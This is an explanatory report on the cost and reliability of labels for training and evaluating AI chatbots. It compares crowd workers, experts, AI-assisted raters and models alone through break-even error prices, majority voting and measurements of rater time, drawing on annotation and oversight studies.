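# The cost of a reliable label with and without AI-assisted review

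## How labels are made and why their cost matters

A label is a recorded judgment about one item, such as "this claim is false" or "answer A is better". The companies that build AI chatbots buy labels in very large numbers, because a chatbot can give fluent answers to almost any question, right or wrong, and somebody has to judge the answers. For the first few years, a person working alone usually made these judgments. Today a second AI model may look up the evidence, draft the judgment or replace the person altogether. These arrangements differ in cost and in the number of mistakes they leave, so a developer has to consider both together.

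### What developers do with labels

Developers use labels to train models and to test them. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, warns that the preferred answer may not be correct. Both answers may be wrong, and the label records only which is better.

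Testing, or evaluation, more often calls for a label on a single answer. For example, a developer can label a sample of a chatbot's output to estimate what share of its factual sentences are true or how often its medical advice is unsafe. Evaluation also needs reference labels, usually set by experts, which people treat as correct when they measure how accurate a rater or a model is. Models now do much of the routine scoring, according to Lambert, but people still have to write the tests and supply the reference labels.

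Some labels cost almost nothing because a program can do the checking, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Labels that a program can't check are expensive, and developers have to keep buying them. Lambert reports that preference labels work best when they concern answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, because models differ in how they write. A developer therefore cannot buy one set of labels and reuse it for years. Data vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and the labels go stale if the buyer has no training run ready for them. Collecting human preferences well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Partly for that reason, many new teams start with labels from a model instead.

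### Why hard tasks call for experts

Choosing the more readable of two answers takes no special training, so crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, can do it well enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns simple preferences and judgments of fluency to crowd workers, and judgments of technical accuracy and safety to experts. It treats experts as indispensable for medical advice.

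Lay readers often cannot see the mistakes that matter in a medical answer. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbot answers through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Mercor's experts grade against a rubric, a list of criteria that they write after consulting others in their field. Chiao finds some of the answers misleading, alarmist or not quite safe, though an untrained reader would probably find them sensible.

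An expert is a rater with the training or professional qualification that the task requires, so the same person can be an expert on one item and a non-expert on the next. The sought-after workers in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* include litigators and air traffic controllers, who would be non-experts on each other's subjects. Mercor also advertises for "generalists", who check AI search output for errors and must write and reason well but need no particular profession.

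Experts label slowly mainly because the work itself takes a long time. *Metric Match* (2026) gives the example of oncology, where some labelling tasks take several hours and specialists may still disagree about the answer. A disputed item needs a second or third specialist, which multiplies the hours.

Expert raters are also hard to get. Lambert writes that data vendors can organise only so many people, and that buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can provide, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report. Foody sells access to experts and has reason to overstate demand, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but Lambert also describes a shortage from the buyer's side. The workforce has also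 shifted towards experts, who now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

### Scalable oversight

Developers want expert-quality labels for fewer expert hours, and the obvious thing to try is having an AI help the rater. Researchers study this under the name scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

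Amodei's version of scalable oversight concerns a shortage of human attention, and Bowman's concerns a shortage of human competence. AI might ease either shortage by cutting the time an expert needs or by letting a cheaper rater handle an item that would otherwise go to an expert. In both versions, AI is meant to help people judge work that they could not easily judge alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of items.

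### Six protocols and one sentence about algae

A protocol is the procedure for labeling an item, which specifies who rates it, what help they get, how many times it is rated, and who decides the label. The cost comparison covers six protocols.

| Protocol | Who sets the label | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted non-expert | A crowd worker or generalist | Nothing |
| Unassisted expert | A rater with the relevant qualification | Nothing |
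| Assisted non-expert | A crowd worker or generalist | Evidence, a critique or a draft label |
| Assisted expert | A rater with the relevant qualification | Evidence, a critique or a draft label |
| Model alone | The model | The label |
| Routed mixture | A model, an assisted rater or an expert, depending on the item | Labels for some items and a signal for sorting them |

An example from Jain and colleagues can be followed through all six. They worked with sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and their paper includes an invented example of one. A user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot explains that algae bloom when the water has abundant nutrients, particularly phosphorus and nitrogen, and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater has to label that last sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported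 or disputed. The researchers count every label except "accurate" as inaccurate when scoring. The reference label for this sentence is "accurate".

The unassisted non-expert is a Prolific worker who was not selected for fact-checking skill. She reads a short tutorial, passes a comprehension quiz, then sees the sentence along with the rest of the chatbot's answer. She has to work out that "these elements" means phosphorus and nitrogen, search for a page she trusts, and choose a label. Because workers make different mistakes, developers often collect several labels for the same item and keep the most common.

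An unassisted expert does the same job but has training in fact-checking, which is the relevant qualification for this task. A lake ecologist could presumably label the algae sentence without looking anything up, but the next sentence might be about tax law. For their reference labels, Jain and colleagues used a pool of raters trained in fact-checking, had three of them label each sentence, and kept the majority verdict. When experts also supply the reference labels, accuracy measurements tend to miss the experts' own mistakes, which complicates any cost comparison.

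In the assisted version, the Prolific worker sees a blue box above the sentence, with a title that marks it as an experimental AI fact-check and a warning that it could mislead. The fullest version of the box contains the web searches a model ran, the quotations it selected from the results, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and a confidence figure. A simpler version contains only the searches and quotations. For the algae sentence, she might read two quoted lines about phosphorus and algal growth instead of searching for them herself. She still chooses the label. The risk is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. A worker who sees a verdict can adopt it without reading anything else in the box.

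In the assisted-expert protocol, the trained fact-checker gets the same box. The expert would probably learn less from it and notice a poor source more readily. Much of the saving would then have to come from shorter review time. Reading two quotations should take less time than finding them, and each minute saved is worth more at an expert's wage.

A model can also label the sentence without a person. Jain and colleagues built one that breaks the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains whether they support the claim, and gives an overall rating. They run it 50 times on every sentence, discard the runs that fail an automatic format check, and use the most common rating as the label. The model's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating. If 33 runs remain and 31 of them rate the algae sentence accurate, the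 label is "accurate" with 94% confidence.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. When several people vote on a label, their scattered mistakes partly cancel. If a model systematically misjudges one kind of item, most of its runs will probably make the same mistake on every similar item, so a vote among them is unlikely to correct it.

The last protocol, the routed mixture, chooses whether a model, an assisted rater or an expert labels each item. Suppose the developer sets a cut-off at 60% confidence. The algae sentence, at 94%, keeps the model's label and no person reads it. If only 18 of the 33 runs had agreed, the confidence would have been 55% and the sentence would have gone to a person, with or without the blue box. The scheme depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Labels given 90% confidence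 should be right 90% of the time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a different mixture, in which the developer directs the limited expert effort to cases where several models disagree. The developer then uses the experts' feedback to revise the codebook, the written instructions that the models follow when they label everything else.

### What to count

A fair comparison of the six protocols counts rater time, wages, inference and set-up, and residual error.

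Rater time is all the paid working time that people spend on the labels. It includes the Prolific worker's tutorial and quiz, her searching, her reading of the blue box, and every repeat when several people label the same sentence. The cost of that time depends on who does the work, so saving ten minutes of a crowd worker's time saves less money than saving ten minutes of an oncologist's. For this reason, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, keeps minutes and dollars separate.

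Inference cost is the cost of running the model on the items, which for the algae sentence means 50 runs, each with its own web searches. Set-up costs come before the first label, and here they included a good deal of skilled human work. Jain and colleagues had skilled raters write worked fact-checks for the model to imitate, and prepared a detailed tutorial to teach those raters the method. They also built the automatic format check and collected preference labels from the same raters to train a reward model, which selects the run that goes into the blue box. A developer pays for most of this once, so it adds a lot to the cost of each label in a batch of a thousand sentences and very little in a batch of a million.

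Residual error is the share of final labels that are still wrong when the protocol is finished. A price per label leaves it out, because that price is the total bill divided by all the labels, right and wrong. Letting more errors through is therefore an easy way to lower the price. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Judged by time alone, the second analyst did far better, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to deal with them.

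A rater who clicks "accurate" whenever the AI assistant does will label more sentences in an hour than a colleague who opens the links, so each label will cost less. But the wrong labels cost money later, often from another budget, when a developer trains a model on them or publishes a score based on them. To compare protocols, the developer has to add this later cost, which is the number of wrong labels multiplied by what each one costs afterwards, to the price of the labeling. The cost of a wrong label depends on how it is used. An error on a sentence about lake algae may cost next to nothing, while an error on a sentence about a drug dose could cost a great deal.

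## Cost per label, per correct label and per label at a set reliability

Adding the cost of wrong labels to the price of labeling takes three numbers: the cost per label, c, the residual error, e, and the error price, L, which is what one wrong label costs its user later. A share e of the labels will each cost L, so the average total cost of a label is

c + eL

Suppose a developer pays $2,000 for 1,000 labels and 5% of them are wrong. If each wrong label later costs $50, the 50 wrong labels add $2,500, and the total comes to $4.50 per label.

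Many comparisons use only c, the cost per label. Others use the cost per correct label, c/(1 − e), which is the total cost divided by the number of correct labels. In this batch that is $2,000 over 950 labels, or about $2.11. The 50 wrong labels add only about eleven cents to the cost per label, and the increase would be the same for lake algae as for drug doses because the formula does not account for how serious a mistake is.

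A buyer who can't put a price on an error can instead set a limit, such as no more than 5% of labels wrong, and find the cheapest protocol that meets it. That protocol's cost is the cost per label at a set reliability.

### The error price at which the choice changes

Take two protocols, and let protocol 1 be the one that costs more and makes fewer mistakes. Their total costs are equal when c₁ + e₁L = c₂ + e₂L. Solving for L gives the break-even error price:

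L = (c₁ − c₂) / (e₂ − e₁)

The numerator is the extra money spent on each label, and the denominator is the reduction in the share of wrong labels. The ratio is the price of avoiding one wrong label, so protocol 1 is worth buying only if a wrong label would cost more than that. If one protocol is both cheaper and more accurate, the buyer can choose it without knowing what a wrong label would cost.

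Health economists have long used the same ratio to compare treatments. They divide the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra health it brings, and call the result the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. A health system compares this ratio with the most it is willing to pay per unit of health. In an October 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Lijo applied the idea to AI assistance, with minutes in place of money and undetected errors in place of health. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. Eighteen divided by 0.03 is 600, so the tool saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

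Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, had already worked out a version in dollars for choosing between language models. They define the price of an error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one, and they add a price for waiting. On difficult maths problems, they compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which cost more because they work through a problem at length before answering. When waiting was free, the reasoning models were better value if a mistake cost more than one cent. Including a waiting price of $10 a minute raised that threshold a thousandfold, to $10.

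This invented example compares three protocols. An unassisted expert takes 10 minutes per item at $120 an hour and gets 4% of items wrong. An assisted non-expert takes 6 minutes per item at $30 an hour, uses $0.30 of inference, and gets 7% wrong. A model alone costs $0.30 per item and gets 12% wrong.

| Protocol | Cost per label | Residual error | Cost per correct label | Total cost at an error price of $10 | Total cost at $100 | Total cost at $1,000 |
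|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted expert | $20.00 | 4% | $20.83 | $20.40 | $24.00 | $60.00 |
| Assisted non-expert | $3.30 | 7% | $3.55 | $4.00 | $10.30 | $73.30 |
| Model alone | $0.30 | 12% | $0.34 | $1.50 | $12.30 | $120.30 |

Using an assisted non-expert instead of the model costs $3.00 more per label and avoids five errors per hundred labels, so the two options break even when a wrong label costs $3.00/0.05, or $60. Using an expert instead of the assisted non-expert costs another $16.70 per label and avoids three more errors per hundred, so those two break even at about $557. The model is therefore the cheapest choice when a wrong label costs less than $60, the assisted non-expert between $60 and about $557, and the expert above that.

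The comparison has to include every available protocol. The expert and the model break even at an error price of about $246, where each has a total cost of nearly $30, so a buyer who compared only those two might conclude that experts are worth paying for above that price. But the assisted non-expert's total cost at $246 is only about $20.50. If assisted non-experts got more than about 10.8% of items wrong, they would not be the best choice at any error price.

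Break-even prices are sensitive to small changes in the error rates, because error rates often differ by only a few points. If the expert's true error rate were 5% rather than 4%, the upper threshold would rise from $557 to $835. At 3% it would fall to about $418. The buyer's estimate of L can be much rougher. Zellinger and Thomson found that the best choice often stays the same over a wide range of error prices, and in this example the assisted non-expert is the best choice across a ninefold range. They guess that a mistake in a hospital's medical notes costs more than $100 and that one in an online shop's search results costs about $1. At those prices, the shop would use the model and the hospital would need a person.

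### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Lijo calculated a break-even from an experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt writing. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Because GPT-4 improved both speed and quality on these tasks, judging the result doesn't require putting a price on errors.

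The researchers also chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Participants used interview comments and financial data to write a memo with a recommendation, and graders judged whether the recommendation was correct. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 alone took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those with GPT-4 and the overview took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time.

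GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes per task and added 13.9 wrong answers per hundred, so it broke even at about 49 minutes per wrong answer. Lijo gets about 47 minutes for GPT-4 with the overview. Assistance therefore saved time overall on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes, which is a little longer than the whole task took without AI. It would roughly have broken even if someone always noticed the mistake immediately and could simply redo the task. A client who acts on the wrong recommendation would probably lose much more than 48 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade.

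In MIT Sloan's account of the experiment, Dell'Acqua said that participants would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI, which is over-reliance. Lijo points out that even participants who trusted the model the right amount may have had little reason to check it, because a wrong memo in an experiment harms nobody. The 48-minute figure also comes from GPT-4, and newer models, which have long since overtaken it, might do better on the same task.

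The calculation requires an error rate, which many studies don't report. Lijo also looked at a trial in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better. The trial reported quality as a score, so we can't compute how many wrong diagnoses the extra two minutes prevented.

### Why the cost per correct label misleads

In the invented example, the cost per correct label is $0.34 for the model, $3.55 for the assisted non-expert and $20.83 for the expert. The model is cheaper by a factor of ten or more on this measure, whether a wrong label costs a cent or a million dollars, because the formula does not include the price of an error.

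Dividing by 1 − e would make sense if the buyer could see which labels were wrong and replace them at the same price until every label was right. A wrong label would then cost only as much as its replacement, and c/(1 − e) does equal c + eL when L is c/(1 − e). So ranking the three protocols by cost per correct label means pricing the model's mistakes at 34 cents and the expert's at $20.83, although a wrong label does the same harm in either case.

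But the buyer doesn't know which labels are wrong. The model's 12 wrong labels in every hundred look just like the 88 correct ones, and all hundred go into the training data or the published score. A program that picks "accurate" or "inaccurate" at random has the lowest cost per correct label of any protocol, because it costs almost nothing to run and is right about half the time, but its labels are useless.

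*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure for settings where the buyer can tell right answers from wrong ones. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a particular problem, calculated as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is four times the price of an attempt. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues also include a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right, and for each problem they take whichever option is cheapest.

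The cheapest way to get a correct answer to a 2024 problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, cost $15.33 on average when the only model available was the small Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 when it was OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone with the answer key to these problems can stop as soon as an attempt is correct. A developer buying labels has no such key, since a program that could reliably tell right labels from wrong ones would make buying them unnecessary. Assuming a nearly perfect expert also does more harm in labeling, where the difference between an expert's 4% error rate and a non-expert's 7% can decide which one to hire.

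Erol and colleagues calculate the cost-of-pass separately for each problem. An average for a whole batch would hide the difference between a model that makes random errors on 12% of items, which repeat attempts can usually fix, and one that always fails on the same 12%.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) gives real figures for two groups of human raters. The raters read Reddit comments containing "they" and decided whether the word meant several people, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. One group was Prolific workers who had listed English language skills, and the other was students who had done well in linguistics classes in Zurich.

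| | Crowd workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Cost per 100 correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |

The crowd workers cost less per correct label, but nearly a third of their labels are wrong, compared with less than a fifth of the students' labels. Each student label costs about 28 cents more, and the students make about 12 fewer mistakes per hundred labels, so the students are the less expensive choice if a wrong label costs the researcher more than about $2.26. At $30 an hour, $2.26 pays for four and a half minutes of work, and most researchers would probably spend at least that long finding and fixing a wrong label. The $2.26 figure is rough because only seven students took part and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

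Hartmann also reports a third price. After discarding 23 of the 41 crowd workers for poor performance, Hartmann had paid $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The students look cheaper than that, but the comparison is unfair to the crowd workers because the students' price doesn't reflect the same selection. Hartmann dropped raters who scored below chance on comments that needed extra context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Only two of the seven students passed the same selection, which would raise the students' price to about $241 per 100 usable labels. Hartmann could select raters by accuracy only because reference labels for these comments already existed, and an ordinary buyer has them for a small sample at most.

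The same distortion appears when researchers compare models. In a pilot for *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of how accurately language models search, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest cost per correct answer, at under four cents, compared with nine cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing each model's total bill by its cost per correct answer gives three correct answers for nano and nine for Gemini.

### Buying reliability by repetition

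A developer can also raise reliability without hiring an expert, by taking a majority vote among several raters. If there are two possible labels, n raters (an odd number) and a chance p that each rater is right, and if the raters make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right. If each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority of three raters is right about 84% of the time, five 90% and seven 93%. Each extra pair of raters costs the same as the last but improves accuracy by less.

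In the invented example, three assisted non-experts cost $9.90 per item, about half the expert's $20. If each gets 7% of items wrong and their errors are independent, the formula gives an error rate of 1.4% for their majority vote, about a third of the expert's. A developer with a 5% limit on errors would therefore choose the non-experts. Because they are both cheaper and more accurate, no price per error would justify hiring the expert.

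The best-known evidence that several non-expert labels can replace an expert label comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). They collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and compared them with existing expert labels. In one task, people rated 100 headlines for how strongly each expressed six emotions and how positive or negative it was overall. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings matched those of the other experts, then counted how many non-experts' ratings they had to average to match the experts equally well. Across the seven types of rating, the average was four non-experts.

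The number of non-experts needed to match one expert varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten fell slightly short of one expert. Workers produced all 7,000 ratings for $2, so at four non-experts per expert, a dollar bought the equivalent of 875 expert ratings. The ratio of four comes from averaging numerical ratings, and other tasks gave different results. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, ten votes reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time on parts of the same material.

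Snow and colleagues also raised accuracy without buying more votes, by weighting each worker's vote according to past accuracy on items that experts had already labeled. In the simplest version of the method, a worker who is right half the time gets no weight, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts against the answer they choose. The weighting added about four percentage points of accuracy on the sentence task. Some of the money still has to go to paying experts to label the items used to score the workers.

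If two people label each item and a third labels it only when they disagree, the final labels are the same as if three people had labeled everything, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. With independent raters who are right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 labels per item instead of 3. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied how to choose which items should get more labels, and concluded that the benefit is substantial for some combinations of label quality and cost. They also point out that when labels are cheap, preparing the items can cost more than labeling them. A second label on an item that is already prepared may then be better value for money than a first label on a new one.

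Erol and colleagues, by contrast, found no economic benefit from majority voting. They had models answer each question three or four times and took the most common answer, and the cost-of-pass did not improve on any of their six benchmarks. The measure makes this result nearly inevitable. At a 75% success rate, the cost-of-pass for single attempts is 1.33 times the price of an attempt. Three votes cost three times as much and succeed 84% of the time, so their cost-of-pass is 3.56 times that price. Buying single attempts until one succeeds is almost always cheaper than voting, but the buyer must be able to recognise a right answer. Buyers of labels can't, so voting is useful to them.

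### When raters make the same mistakes

The voting formula assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, which can be far from true. In a study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, unassisted Prolific raters were right 75.1% of the time. Five independent raters with that accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the study's majority vote reached 80.6%, less than three independent raters would have achieved.

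Part of the shortfall may come from ties, because they marked a sentence "inaccurate" whenever the vote was tied. Six independent raters, each right 75.1% of the time, would tie on about 13% of sentences. If most of the sentences were accurate, most of those ties would count as mistakes. But even if every tie did, the six raters would still get about 83% of sentences right.

Items that are hard for everyone can explain much of the rest. In an invented example, 70% of sentences are easy and raters get them right 90% of the time, while the other 30% contain a trap and raters get them right only 40% of the time. The average rater is right 75% of the time. A majority vote of five raters gets 99% of the easy sentences right but only 32% of the hard ones, because most raters fall into the trap. Overall accuracy is 79%, close to the real result. With hundreds of raters it would drop to 70%, below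 the accuracy of a single rater, because the majority would be wrong on every hard sentence.

The human vote was right 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where DeepMind's model was least confident, and only about 82% of the time on the rest. Sentences that were hard for the model therefore do not account for the gap. If hard items explain it, many of them must have been hard for people but not for the model.

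Raters can also make the same mistake because they open the same misleading web page or misread an instruction in the same way. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many raters labeled a "they" that referred to these words as an unspecified person, apparently because they remembered a different grammatical rule. A vote among them would have confirmed the answer that Hartmann had marked as wrong. Hartmann decided that the instructions were inconsistent and revised the scheme. In Snow and colleagues' study, nine of ten workers disagreed with the expert label for the word "president" in a sentence about Egypt, and the expert label turned out to be wrong. A lopsided vote against a reference label can therefore mean either that the raters share an error or that the reference label is wrong, and someone has to look at the item to find out which.

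More votes can still help when raters' errors overlap, but each extra vote removes fewer errors. DeepMind's raters cut their error rate from 24.9% to 19.4% by voting, which took about 4.5 extra ratings per sentence. The vote was therefore worth paying for only if a wrong label cost more than about 82 times as much as a single rating. With five independent raters, that threshold would have been only about 27 times. If the three assisted non-experts in the invented example reduced their errors by the same proportion as DeepMind's raters, their vote would be wrong on about 5.5% of items instead of 1.4%. That is above the 5% limit, and the vote would be the cheapest choice only if a wrong label cost between roughly $430 and $690.

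## Measuring cost in rater time

The expert in the invented example took 10 minutes over every item, but real items vary. Labeling a thousand one-line answers at a minute each takes about 17 hours of rater time, while labeling a thousand long answers at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours. The number of labels is most misleading as a measure of rater time when a developer compares two protocols that differ in which items raters see or how long each item takes, and AI assistance can change both.

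### From counting labels to timing people

For the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text from the early 1990s, a program labeled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and people corrected the labels. Labeling by hand took twice as long as correcting the program's labels and left about 50% more errors.

In 2008 a group at Brigham Young University tried to predict how many hours such a project would take. Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, ran a web study with annotators of different skill levels and backgrounds. Participants corrected draft labels, one word or one sentence at a time. The accuracy of the drafts varied, as it would while a program learned from its corrections. The formula for whole sentences appears in Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), *Assessing the Costs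 of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*. In seconds, it is

t = 3.795l + 5.387c + 12.57

Here l is the number of words in the sentence and c is the number of draft labels that need correcting. A 20-word sentence with two wrong labels takes about 99 seconds. With a perfect draft it takes about 88, because the rater still has to read and check every word. Improving a draft that is already mostly right therefore saves little time.

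The formula explains only about 18% of the variation in the measured times, so it poorly predicts the time a single sentence will take, and Haertel and colleagues warn that it may not fit other annotators. It also does not show whether correcting a draft is faster than annotating from scratch. The Penn Treebank figures suggest that it is, but Haertel and colleagues assumed this and left testing it to future work.

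Haertel and colleagues used the formula to study active learning, in which the model chooses the items that people label next. Usually it picks the items it is least sure about, because it should learn most from them. They simulated this with Wall Street Journal text whose correct labels they already had, and compared methods of choosing items under several ways of paying annotators.

If annotators are paid a fixed sum per sentence, picking the sentences the model is least certain about works best, and picking the longest ones also does fairly well. If they are paid by the word, picking the longest sentences is worse than picking at random, and picking sentences on which three versions of the model disagree works best. If they are paid by the corrected label, random choice is slightly better than the other methods, which all select sentences that need many corrections. The method that needed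 the fewest hours selected sentences by the model's uncertainty divided by sentence length. It reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random choice, but those hours were calculated with a formula rather than measured.

Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists, one expert and one not, as they labeled texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language of Guatemala, with parts of speech and glosses (short translations or grammatical notes). The researchers varied whether the program chose examples in order, at random or by its own uncertainty, and whether it suggested labels. The expert did best on the examples the program was least sure of and gained little from its suggestions. The non-expert did best with random examples and label suggestions.

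Counting labels would have hidden this difference, because the uncertain examples are more useful for training the model but may take a non-expert much longer to label. However, the experiment had only one person at each level of expertise, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of personal habits. *Semi-automated annotation and active learning for language documentation*, a dissertation on the same problem, reaches a similar conclusion about individual annotators. It adds that the time needed to label a given item also depends on the context in which the annotator labels it.

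Researchers still disagree about how time grows with length. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026), in *CAL-Log*, a paper from the student workshop of this year's Association for Computational Linguistics meeting, propose

C = α + β log(1 + L)

where C is the predicted time, L is the length of the document, α is the fixed cost of turning to a new item and β sets how quickly time rises with length. Their reasoning is that skilled readers skim. They estimate that a 500-word document takes about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one, whereas a formula in simple proportion to length would give ten times. They credit the 1.6 to Ringger and colleagues, but the formula from that study gives a ratio of about 9.4. The tasks are also quite different. Someone who labels every word can't skip any, while someone who decides whether a film review is favourable may need only the last few lines. No single formula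 is likely to suit both.

Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya then had a model pick the items with the most uncertainty per predicted second of labeling, using ten public text collections. On the six where the comparison was possible, the model reached the target accuracy after an average of 38 minutes of labeling. Random selection took 94 minutes, and selecting by uncertainty alone, the standard active-learning method, took 149.

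These minutes are simulated too. The simulated rater reads 250 words a minute, spends three seconds on each new item and slows down with fatigue. Before fatigue, a 500-word document takes 123 seconds and a 50-word one takes 15, so the rater does not skim. A cost formula proportional to length reached the target in 32 minutes, sooner than the logarithmic one, although the logarithmic one did slightly better over the whole budget. Forty-two people also tried a live version, which re-estimates α and β for each person from the last five items. Thirty of them said its estimate of their reading style was at least partly right, but there was no comparison group, so the trial can't show that anyone saved time.

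### What the clock should cover

A study should time the Prolific worker while she reads, searches, decides and records her label for the algae sentence. The assistance in the blue box saves her some searching but gives her more to read, so timing only the searching would overstate the time saved.

Correcting a draft also takes time. *Time Is Effort* (2025) measures how long human editors need to fix text that two automatic grammar correction tools have already edited. With the tools, editors needed less time and produced better final text. The interface can matter as much as the quality of the draft. In a translation tool that Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) describe in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, raters can change the severity of an error with a click, but to move a highlighted error by a few letters they have to delete it and mark it again. Raters often did this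 even though the position has no effect on the score. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling them to leave a highlight alone if it is roughly right.

Rater time includes time spent waiting for the model. Drafts prepared overnight take no rater time, but drafts written while the rater watches do. In active learning, the rater may also have to wait while the model retrains between batches. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya retrained a neural network from its starting point at every round of their simulations, but their estimates of rater time don't include this waiting. For the live tool, they switched to a much smaller model that retrains in under a second.

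Raters are also paid for time they don't spend labeling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers each labeled 20 quotations and answered two questions that checked whether they understood the task. The whole job took 35 minutes on average. At the measured time per quotation, these 22 items would take 20 to 33 minutes, depending on the experimental condition. The rest of the time presumably went to instructions and a closing questionnaire. A budget based only on the time per quotation would therefore be too low.

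Raters also speed up with practice. In the translation experiment, most of the speedup came in the first 15% of the segments. A pilot of twenty items therefore tends to overstate the time per item in a large job, and a comparison is unfair if one group has had more practice.

The total should also include rejected work, such as the hours of the 23 crowd workers whom Hartmann paid and then dropped, and the time spent settling disagreements (adjudication). In the earlier example, where a third rater only breaks ties, each item needed 2.4 labels on average. An item that takes one person 5 minutes would therefore take about 12 minutes of rater time, not counting quality checks.

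Recorded rating time should exclude breaks. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Error Span Annotation* that their raters took breaks lasting from a few minutes to several hours with an item still open. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya's live tool checks for such pauses. If an item takes more than five times the rater's recent average, and at least 30 seconds, the tool suggests a break and subtracts the pause. This rule is convenient, but it could also remove time that a rater spent working on a very hard item.

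### Three ways to count translation errors

Even when rater time is measured accurately, the researcher has to decide whether to report it per item, per thing the rater marks on the item, or per finished dataset. Machine translation evaluation shows how much this choice can change the result.

Human raters help to rank the translation systems that research and industry teams submit each year to the Conference on Machine Translation. The most thorough protocol has trained experts mark every error and classify it by type and severity. The fastest has raters give each translation a score out of 100, but these scores are noisy. Error span annotation lies between the two. The rater highlights each error, marks it as minor or major without naming its type, and then gives an overall score that can take those errors into account.

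Kocmi and colleagues tested the protocol on 207 English passages, each translated into German by twelve systems and one human translator, for a total of 2,691 translations. Zouhar and colleagues tested the assisted version on the same material. In that version, GPT-4 highlights errors before the rater sees the text. They wanted it to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a wrong highlight is quicker than finding a missed error. The rater corrects the highlights and sets the score alone.
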